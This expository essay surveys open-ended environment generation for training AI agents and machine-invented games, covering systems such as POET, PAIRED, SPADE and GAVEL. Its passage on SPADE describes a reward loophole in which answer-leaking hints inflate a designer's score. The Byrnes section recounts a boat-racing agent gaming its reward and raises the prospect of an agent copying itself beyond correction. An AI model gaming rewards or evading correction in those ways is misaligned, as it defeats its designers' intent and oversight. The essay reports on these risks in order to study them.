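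POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber published in 2019, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one walker on an easy course and repeats four steps:

1. It makes new courses by slightly changing the numbers of existing ones.
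2. It tries out walkers on them and discards any course where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Of the rest, it prefers those least like earlier courses.
3. It trains a separate walker on each course.
4. From time to time, it tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The fourth step can help a walker that has settled into a bad habit. In one run, it did so by a route no one had planned. The walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on one knee. A copy moved to a harder course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Its upright descendant later returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffler, which had not improved with further practice there.

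POET's list of numbers limited what it could produce. It could make a stump taller, but it could not describe a moving platform or a door. POET could not change this encoding itself, so in 2020 the researchers replaced the list with a small neural network that draws the shape of the ground, which allowed a much greater variety of landscapes. The improved version kept producing new courses that its walkers could learn to cross long after the original had run out.

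### PAIRED: a reward for regret

POET finds new courses by making random changes. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a generator to design them. A generator that earned a reward whenever the learner failed could simply make impossible tasks, so PAIRED trains two learners, a protagonist and an antagonist. The generator's reward for an environment e is

regret(e) = antagonist's score on e − protagonist's score on e.

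Suppose that the generator can draw one of three mazes.

| Maze | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A winding corridor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

PAIRED's generator chooses the corridor because the antagonist's score shows that a much higher score is possible there. A generator that only minimized the protagonist's score would choose the walled-off goal, which teaches the protagonist nothing. If practice raises the protagonist's score in the corridor to 0.7, the regret falls to 0.1 and the generator has to look for another weakness.

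The antagonist receives its own score minus the protagonist's, so it gains by solving whatever the protagonist can't. If all three reach a point where none can do better by changing its own strategy, the protagonist has made its largest possible regret as small as it can. In practice, the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. A difficult maze that neither learner can solve has an estimated regret of 0, just like an impossible one, even though the protagonist might need it later.

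PAIRED's protagonists sometimes solved complicated test mazes that people had drawn, while learners trained on random mazes or on mazes from a hostile generator rarely did. Later methods estimate regret differently but, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), keep the principle that a useful environment should be neither too easy nor too hard for the learner.

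### XLand: a large grammar of games

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, builds games from a grammar, a fixed set of parts and rules for combining them. A goal might be to hold a yellow sphere, or to stay near a purple cube while out of an opponent's sight. The agents trained on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated landscapes. A filter selected games that an agent sometimes did well at but had not mastered, and a second process adjusted the filter's thresholds based on how well the agents were developing. The trained agents made some progress in nearly all of the test games written by people, which included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

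In 2023 DeepMind added rules about what happens when objects touch, and hid some of them from the player. The new agent, AdA, got several attempts at each task, so it could use the first few to find out how the world worked. Its weights didn't change during these attempts, so it relied on its memory of what had happened. On tasks that people had written and AdA had never seen, it adapted about as quickly as human players.

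Like AlphaZero, AdA learned without human games, but it could cope with the kind of rule change that Budd and Scarfe criticise AlphaZero for not handling, because it trained on tasks that each had different rules. As with KataGo, this suggests that AlphaZero's inflexibility comes more from training on a single game than from the lack of human data. AdA's flexibility is also limited, since all its rules came from the same grammar.

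DeepMind put the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰, but a small grammar can generate that many. Suppose a rule turns two objects into a third and there are 50 kinds of object. That gives 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 possible rules, and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose a sequence of five. None of these tasks would involve a conversation or a piece of music, because the grammar has no terms for them.

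### Environments as code

OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the grammar with a programming language. A language model looks at earlier tasks and proposes a new one in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving sections. It then writes physics simulator code that builds the scene, defines the reward and checks whether the agent has succeeded. A language model also compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it seems uninteresting. If the agent fails to learn an accepted task, the system can propose an easier version.

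Jeff Clune, who helped develop both POET and OMNI-EPIC, suggested in 2019 that an agent might be able to keep learning in what he called a Darwin-complete search space. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes this as a space that includes any type of environment. A general programming language comes close. Given enough time and memory, it can express any environment that a computer could run, including Go, hide-and-seek, every game in XLand, and games that nobody has thought of.

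An environment that can be written as code may still be hard to find. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ texts of 2,000 characters, vastly more than the number of legal positions in Go. Almost none of these texts would run as a program, and fewer still would make a worthwhile task. OMNI-EPIC relies on a language model to find good ones, and that model was trained on a great deal of human writing about what is possible and what is interesting.

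The same approach can serve a goal that people chose. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), generated environments helped agents keep progressing in Craftax, a difficult existing game in which players must survive and gradually acquire better tools.

### SPADE: training the designer as well

OMNI-EPIC's language model does not get better at designing tasks through training. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model both to write environments and to act in them. Absolute Zero's model wrote individual coding problems, whereas SPADE's model writes environments that can respond to an agent over many turns. In a simple environment, the program picks a secret word, marks the letters in each guess and stops after six tries.

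The designer first reads a passage that people wrote, for instance from a science textbook or a physics forum. It writes an environment in Python, and the system discards any that don't run. The designer also writes a hint, and the agent then attempts the task both with and without it. The designer's regret is

average score with the hint − average score without it.

The agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In one task, the agent averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, for a regret of 0.35. If it had scored the same both ways, including by failing both times, the regret would have been 0.

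This measure has a loophole. Suppose an environment requires a password that appears only in the hint. The agent would always succeed with the hint and never without it, so regret would be as high as possible, but the agent would learn nothing useful. The instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, but Liu and colleagues say that one hint gave away the key pattern "almost outright". The rest of the reward probably helps, because regret has a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 depends on how close the agent's success rate without a hint is to a target of 40% to 60%, and an environment with a password the agent can't guess would score low on that part.

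The table shows the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight tests it was not trained on. The scores for the SPADE variants come from the best checkpoint, which may inflate all of them slightly.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.2 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without the human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without a memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
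| SPADE with an untrained designer and no memory | 40.5 |
| A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |

A designer that adapts to the agent therefore did better than a fixed set of environments from a model that Liu and colleagues consider stronger. Generating new environments is not enough by itself, since the version with an untrained designer and no memory made the agent much worse.

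The average combines large gains on some tests with small gains on others. Four of the tests consist of puzzles that programs generate from human designs, and SPADE's scores on these rose by an average of 13.2 points. The other four are two mathematics competitions, a set of science questions and a coding test, where the average gain was 2.9 points. On the mathematics competitions alone, SPADE gained about 1 point. With two smaller models, human-built environments produced better mathematics scores than SPADE did. What the agent learned in generated environments therefore transfers to tasks people made, but most strongly to those that resemble its practice.

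SPADE also depends on human writing for variety. By the researchers' measure, 100 of its environments had the variety of 68 completely different ones. Without the human-written documents, that number fell to 4, and at one point the designer produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. An untrained designer that still had the documents produced as much variety as the trained one. Training mainly affected difficulty. In physics tasks, for example, the share of environments that gave the agent the relevant formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%.

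### Agents in generated worlds

Code describes an environment exactly, but writing a realistic forest or city in code takes enormous effort. Generative world models instead produce the next image from the previous ones and the agent's action. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used one, Genie 3, to train SIMA 2, an agent that sees a screen and controls a keyboard and mouse as a human player would.

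SIMA 2 is based on Google's language model Gemini. It learned to act mostly from recordings of people playing video games, with reinforcement learning afterwards. Without that training, Gemini succeeded at only 3% to 7% of the tasks in those games. SIMA 2 then practised without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model set a task based on the current scene, SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored the recording from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 learned from these scored attempts.

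The researchers first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not been trained on. At first, SIMA 2 reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It eventually passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. Because Gemini also gave these final scores, SIMA 2 might partly have learned what Gemini overrates. A separate check, in which people told SIMA 2 what to do, is more convincing. After practising tasks that Gemini had set, it got much further through the game and built a shelter within an hour.

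SIMA 2 practised in realistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, and on most of the test tasks set in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The SIMA Team calls this a preliminary example of learning inside a universal world model. Clune had proposed this kind of network as one route to a Darwin-complete space.

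"Universal" overstates what these models can do now. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), a Google DeepMind page, announced a successor in October 2026 with sound and more realistic physics. It reports that the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, that details can drift over time, and that having several independent agents share a world remains a research problem. A game of Go needs a board that stays consistent for hours, which a few lines of Python can track perfectly, and hide-and-seek needs several agents. The page lists training agents like SIMA as a future application, so Genie 4 doesn't yet add any results on whether agents learn better in such worlds.

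NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, an abstract for a keynote talk, says that the model makes it possible to train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 is not aware of the agent's goal and only simulates the results of its actions. People or other models have to decide which environments an agent needs. PAIRED's generator chose environments to suit the learner, but it could draw only small mazes, a far narrower range than Genie 3 can produce.

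### Applying the three tests

| System | Encoding | Standard for keeping a task | What learning can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | One simulated world with varying layouts | None; every layout counts | How the opponents play |
| POET | A list of terrain measurements | A score between two limits, and difference from earlier courses | Which courses pass |
| PAIRED | Blocks on a grid | Regret between two learners | Which mazes the generator draws |
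| XLand | A grammar of objects, goals and rules | A filter for difficulty | Which games pass, and in 2021 the filter's thresholds |
| OMNI-EPIC | Code for a physics simulator | A language model's view of what is interesting | The earlier tasks it uses for comparison |
| SPADE | Python | Regret with a hint, and a target success rate | Which environments the designer writes |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Instructions in words, within one game | Gemini's judgement of what is achievable and useful | Which skills Gemini concentrates on |
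| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | Worlds that Genie 3 can generate | The researchers' choice of scenes and tasks | Nothing about the worlds or tasks |

None of these systems changed its own encoding. Their standards are fixed too, although most measure tasks against the learner's current ability. POET's limits of 50 and 300 never move, but a course that is too hard now may pass later, once the learner has improved. XLand comes closest to changing its standard, because training adjusted the thresholds, but it did so to improve a measure that DeepMind had chosen. On a strict reading, all of these systems sample from a fixed task space, though more effectively than random sampling would.

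The standard should stay fixed because a generator that could rewrite its own reward could give itself the maximum score for the rotating maze.

The encoding test becomes less useful as encodings become more general. POET's list of measurements excluded doors, so replacing the list made a difference. Python can express anything a computer can run, so a system that uses it never needs a larger encoding. Failing the test is then no longer evidence of a limit.

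Wiggins's 2006 argument has a practical consequence here. If transforming a space is a higher-level search through possible sets of rules, then the language used to write the rules determines which sets the search can reach.

SPADE searches at that higher level. Each environment it writes is a set of rules, and its agent explores what those rules allow. If Wiggins is right, SPADE transforms the agent's space every time it writes a new game, while itself exploring the space of Python programs. Boden would probably have counted many of these games as exploration, because they change the rules only superficially. Writing rules for a training exercise also doesn't change an established domain such as Go. That would require people to take up the new game, a problem that systems for inventing board games face directly.

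Human data has become more important as encodings have come to express a wider range of environments. Hide-and-seek, POET, PAIRED and XLand used none, but they worked in small worlds that people had designed carefully. OMNI-EPIC and SPADE can in principle create almost any environment, and they rely on human writing to find the small fraction worth learning in. Self-Play Pretraining is an exception, but its short programs did not have to provide a world to act in. For now, a system that generates complex environments seems to need either a narrow encoding or guidance from a model trained on human data.

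### New to whom?

Budd and Scarfe quote a definition of open-endedness from a 2024 paper by Edward Hughes, Tim Rocktäschel and colleagues. It is based on how well an observer can predict what a system will produce next, so it does not depend on whether a space is fixed. The products must be novel, meaning they become "increasingly unpredictable with respect to the observer's model at any fixed time", and learnable, meaning that "conditioning on a longer history makes artifacts more predictable".

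Suppose an observer studies some of a system's environments and then tries to predict later ones. The numbers measure the observer's error.

| Environments studied | Error on the 200th | Error on the 400th |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | 3 | 5 |
| The first 150 | 2 | 4 |

The error grows from left to right because later environments are further from what the observer knows, which makes them novel. It shrinks from top to bottom because studying more environments helps the observer predict them, which makes them learnable. A designer that keeps repeating one maze fails the novelty condition. A screen of random static fails both conditions, since it is equally unpredictable at every point and watching it for longer doesn't help.

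By this definition, a system can be open-ended without changing its encoding or its standard. It needs a rich enough space and a way to keep finding things in it that the observer has not anticipated but can come to understand. The question about a generator is then how long it can keep finding them. Hughes and colleagues thought that AdA's novelty would eventually level off unless people gave it a richer world, and roughly the same thing happened to the original POET.

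Novelty depends on the observer. Box surfing was new to OpenAI's researchers, but it would not have surprised someone who had worked out every consequence of the simulator's physics. Hughes and colleagues' definition is therefore close to the community reading of Boden's conceptual space, because both depend on what somebody already expects. But it drops her distinction between exploring a space and transforming it. A long series of ingenious mazes might satisfy the definition even if nobody's basic ideas about mazes changed.

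SPADE has not yet passed this test. Its physics tasks became less predictable in at least one way, since they supplied fewer formulas over time, and its agent continued to learn. But its main run lasted only 400 steps, and the definition requires endless novelty, so even perfect results would be only partial evidence. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks measure performance on fixed tasks, not open-ended growth. A more direct experiment would be to show people, or a separate model, the environments from the first part of a run and ask them to predict the later ones. If their errors kept growing as the run went on, but shrank as they studied more environments, the designer would be producing more than variations on what they had already seen.

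## Changing the rules, inventing games and choosing the goal

SPADE's designer writes new rules, but nobody outside the training run has to play by them. Changing chess, or inventing a game that people take up, is a harder test. It involves both the rules and the standard for deciding whether a result is good, neither of which AlphaGo Zero's kind of self-play changes.

### Chess with one rule changed

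Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, examined nine chess variants. The team included Hassabis and Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. For each variant, they trained AlphaZero from random weights, then had it play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move.

One of the nine bans castling, the double move that takes the king to safety behind a rook. In "torpedo" chess, a pawn can advance two squares on any move, not just its first. In "pawn-sideways" chess, a pawn can also step one square to the left or right.

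To estimate what the pieces were worth, the researchers predicted each game's result from nothing but the difference in the number of pieces:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅).

Each d is how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens one player has than the other, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Dividing the fitted weights by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

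| Rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | Knight | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Torpedo | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

A knight moves the same way in all four games, but it is worth fewer pawns in the last two because each pawn can do more. The textbook value of three pawns is therefore a rule of skill that holds only under particular constitutive rules. Self-play can find the new value within a day or so of a rule change. AlphaZero had to learn these games without human data because few people had played them seriously, so there were no expert records to imitate.

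However, people chose the changes and AlphaZero explored what the new rules allowed, much as in Bundy's rugby example. McGourty (2020), in *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, recalls that Kramnik had suggested two of the nine changes at a press conference in 2011, after a run of drawn games between top players.

People also had to judge the results, because the measurements alone could not determine which game was best. Limiting pawns to one square at a time gave players by far the widest choice of openings. The researchers estimated that there were about 8 × 10¹⁶ plausible ways to play the first ten moves on each side, compared with 1.3 × 10¹² in torpedo chess. But 98.8% of the slower games played under this rule were draws. Which of the two games someone prefers would depend on whether they care more about variety or about games that produce a winner.

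Kramnik's favourite was a version in which players can capture their own pieces. Doggers quotes him calling it "simply an improved version of regular chess" in *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*. McGourty ranked ordinary chess above all nine variants.

People have played some of the variants. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later account of the study, reports that four of them became available on Chess.com. In the first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, whereas AlphaZero drew nearly 97% of its slower games under the same rule. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the players in Chennai had little time to think and no established openings to rely on, but they show that a game's draw rate depends on the players as well as the rules.

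### Machines that write rules

Ludi, a program by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, went further in 2007 by proposing the rules itself. It represented each game as a tree, with branches for the board, the pieces, the legal moves and the ways to win. It created new games by swapping and altering the branches of existing games. Computer players then tested each new game by playing against themselves. Browne reports in *Evolutionary Game Design* that a filter for serious flaws removed about 98% of the games. Ludi scored the rest on criteria that Browne had compared with human players' ratings.

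Its best-known game is Yavalath. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making four in a row, but loses by making three in a row without making four. Suppose White has pieces on the first, second and fourth cells of a line. White threatens to fill the third and win, so Black must play there. If that move gives Black three in a row in another direction, Black loses. Much of the game consists of forcing an opponent into such a move.

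The Spanish publisher nestorgames released Yavalath in 2009. By 2012 it ranked 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a website where players rate games. A human designer, Dieter Stein, had tried a similar idea but never found rules that worked. Others later designed at least six games based on Yavalath's principle of rewarding one number while punishing a smaller one. Browne wrote this account for an award entry, so it stresses the successes, but publication and imitation are good evidence that people valued the game.

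*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) combined this approach with a language model. It used games written in Ludii, a programming language with words such as "hop", "slide" and "board" that can describe more than 1,000 traditional and modern games. The model was trained to fill in missing code in 574 of these games. GAVEL then removed parts of 14 other games, had the model write replacements, and repeated the process with the results.

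GAVEL first rejects games that don't run, and those in which random players have too few choices or one side wins much too often. Computer players that look ahead then play ten games, with a quarter of a second per move. Six measures, each from 0.01 to 1, go into the score:

score = 6 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₆).

The six scores measure how balanced the game is, how often somebody wins, how often the game finishes, how often a player has a choice, how much of the board gets used, and how often a player that looks ahead beats a random one. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a single bad result lowers it a lot. Five scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.85.

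To keep its games varied, GAVEL sorts them by their features into a grid of 1,600 cells and keeps the best one in each. In one run it produced 185 new variations. Of these, 130 met the minimum standard, including 29 in cells that no game in the Ludii collection occupied.

YavaGo, one of the games that expert testers singled out, combines Yavalath's winning rule, with both numbers raised by one, and Go's method of capturing by surrounding. This is a clear case of combinational creativity, and Yavalath was itself invented by a machine. YavaGo can be played online, but Todd and colleagues report only a preliminary expert assessment and do not report a following among players. Some other games contained pointless additions, such as dice that no rule used.

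*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that makes games for language models to practise on. The system builds each game from one of three templates, which are based on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and a negotiation game. One language model describes a new game in words, and another writes the code that determines which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. The template fixes the rest, including the reward, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

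Code that runs may still implement the wrong game, so a model from a different family writes its own version from the same description. The system rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results. GameSmith produced 26 new games this way. Including the three original games and changes to rules, size or notation, the total was 336 variants.

Li and colleagues judged the games by what a model could learn from them. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 45.5% on 13 reasoning tests. Learning from a larger model's play on the new games raised its average to 62.5%, compared with 60.6% for the three original games. Further self-play then raised the 62.5% to 64.9%. The new games are useful for training, but Li and colleagues did not consider whether people would enjoy them when selecting them.

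All three systems relied on human work to write their rules. Ludi started from existing games, GAVEL learned from them, and GameSmith used language models and three familiar templates. These systems are evidence that machines can change constitutive rules, but not that removing human data helps them do it.

### As deep as Go?

Hassabis's test of true invention was to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Loukides (2017) had set a similar challenge more than eight years earlier, in *Can AI create a new game?*, and had excluded obvious variations on existing games. Yavalath comes closest among the games described here, because people published it, played it and built on it. It ranks respectably among abstract games, but that is far from the standing Go has held for some three thousand years.

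GAVEL's score could not single out a game as deep as Go, because its measure of strategic depth reaches the maximum if a player that looks ahead always beats a random one. That would be true of Go, but also of many much shallower games.

The score would probably even reject Go. GAVEL stops a test game after 50 moves per player and calls it a draw, to save computing time. By Hassabis's account, move 37 proved decisive about a hundred moves later, well past that limit. If every test game ran that long, the measures for finishing and for producing a winner would both be 0.01. Even with perfect marks on the other four, Go would score

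6 / (4 + 100 + 100) ≈ 0.03.

Researchers could measure depth better by training a program like AlphaZero on each promising game and counting how many successive versions clearly beat the one before. A shallow game would allow only a few such improvements. This method would be expensive, and it still wouldn't measure elegance, because a game with hundreds of arbitrary exceptions might take a program just as long to master as an elegant one.

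### The problem of value

One of the nine chess variants shows why a learner can't choose its own standard by learning more. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, which is called stalemate. In the variant, the player who forces stalemate wins. A program trained under the first rule learns that forcing stalemate is worth 0, and one trained under the second learns that it is worth 1. Neither program learns anything about which rule makes the better game, however strong it becomes.

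To compare the rules, someone has to add another measure, such as the share of games with a winner. By that measure the new rule is slightly better, with 0.8 percentage points fewer draws at one minute per move. But no number of games can show whether fewer draws make chess better, either. A program can learn to satisfy any measure its designers give it, but it needs a further standard to judge whether that measure is good.

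Many kinds of design can be tested without relying on taste. As *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* points out, engineers can try an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, but games have no equivalent. Nelson, Togelius and colleagues add that a game generator's format for rules and method of scoring can carry its designers' expertise and style. Even a generator that was given no human games may therefore reflect its designers' taste.

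The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would still get their goals from people. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to control such agents, agrees with Silver and Sutton that they will learn mostly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he objects that someone must still write the reward the agents pursue, and that nobody knows how to write one that would be safe for a very capable agent. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, a program scored highly by spinning in circles instead of completing the course. Programmers can usually correct the reward after seeing such a failure, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can do something irreversible first, such as copying itself elsewhere. The best answer is Silver and Sutton's own proposal to change the reward when users are unhappy, so that nobody has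 to get it right at the start. That is a good answer for mistakes people can notice and undo, but a much weaker one for the mistakes that worry Byrnes most.

### Where a new standard might come from

**Novelty search** drops the original goal and rewards a system for producing something unlike what it has produced before. A common formula is

novelty(x) = average distance from b(x) to its k nearest earlier neighbours,

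where b(x) is a list of numbers that describes x. This can help when the direct route to a goal leads to a dead end, because the system has a reason to leave it. But people usually choose the description, which determines what counts as new.

Suppose b records only a board's width and the average length of a game, and a four-in-a-row game has the description (9, 30). Making the board wider gives (12, 40), a distance of about 10.4. Adding Yavalath's rule that three in a row loses might give (9, 28), a distance of 2. The dull change then gets a novelty score about five times as high as the inventive one. GAVEL starts with a much richer description of 510 features, but it compresses them to two numbers that capture only about 28% of the variation. Novelty also doesn't measure quality, so GAVEL needs its other score too.

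**Learning progress** rewards a system for whatever it is getting better at:

reward = error before practice − error after practice.

A reward for learning progress gives a system nothing for random noise or for a game it has already mastered, and the same is true of the related reward in Self-Play Pretraining. The main attraction of learning progress is that what earns a reward changes as the system learns, without any human examples.

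A fixed reward of this kind might even lead a learner to adopt goals that nobody gave it. In the discussion of his essay, Byrnes suggests that people have no built-in reward for solving the Riemann hypothesis, but want to solve it because they have drives to satisfy their curiosity and to be admired. Similarly, a curious program might come to care about a game it had invented. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a fixed reward limits a learner to its designers' idea of what is good.

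But a game can be learnable without being worth learning. Imagine a game whose players must memorise an arbitrary bonus for each of 10,000 positions. If practice reduces a program's error from 0.5 to 0.3 in both this game and Go, the program earns the same score for each, 0.2. People also decide how to measure the error, how much practice to allow and what sort of learner to use, and a different learner might make progress on different games.

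**Learned human preferences** would exclude the memory game, because people could say they dislike it. A common method shows people pairs of games and fits a score s to each, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If A's score is 1 point higher, the formula predicts that about 73% of people will prefer it. A program can then apply what it has learned to games that nobody has rated. Browne's comparison of Ludi's criteria with human ratings was an early step in this direction. Ludi and the human testers both ranked Ndengrod first. Nathan (2018), in *Cameron Browne’s “Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games”*, notes that Yavalath came second with the testers.

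Here the standard comes entirely from people and reflects what they liked when the researchers asked. That is a problem for the changes that would count as transformation. A model trained on the tastes of Viennese concertgoers in 1913 would have given Schoenberg's music a low score. Even experts can misjudge a change before they see it in use. Kramnik expected many more decisive games if stalemate counted as a win, and was surprised when AlphaZero's games showed little difference.

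**A community of players** can revise its standard through experience. Ludi invented Ndengrod with a trapezium-shaped board, but people moved the game to Yavalath's hexagonal board so that the publisher could sell the games as a set. Browne reports that players later found the original board better, because its sharp corners allow more varied tactics. The players learned the value of these corners by playing; no one had given Ludi a rule about them, and the people who changed the board had not seen their value either.

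Of the four standards, only this one is known to have changed what people value in a game, but it is slow. Kramnik thought players would need decades to develop no-castling openings to the depth of ordinary chess, even with computers. A community also can't rate thousands of games a day for a training run, so a program has to select the few that people will try. Its criteria will influence which games people get the chance to like.

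Programs could also form a community, choosing which games to play and dropping those they no longer learned from. They might develop shared preferences that no designer had planned. Those preferences could change what the programs play, but would change a human game only if people came to share them.
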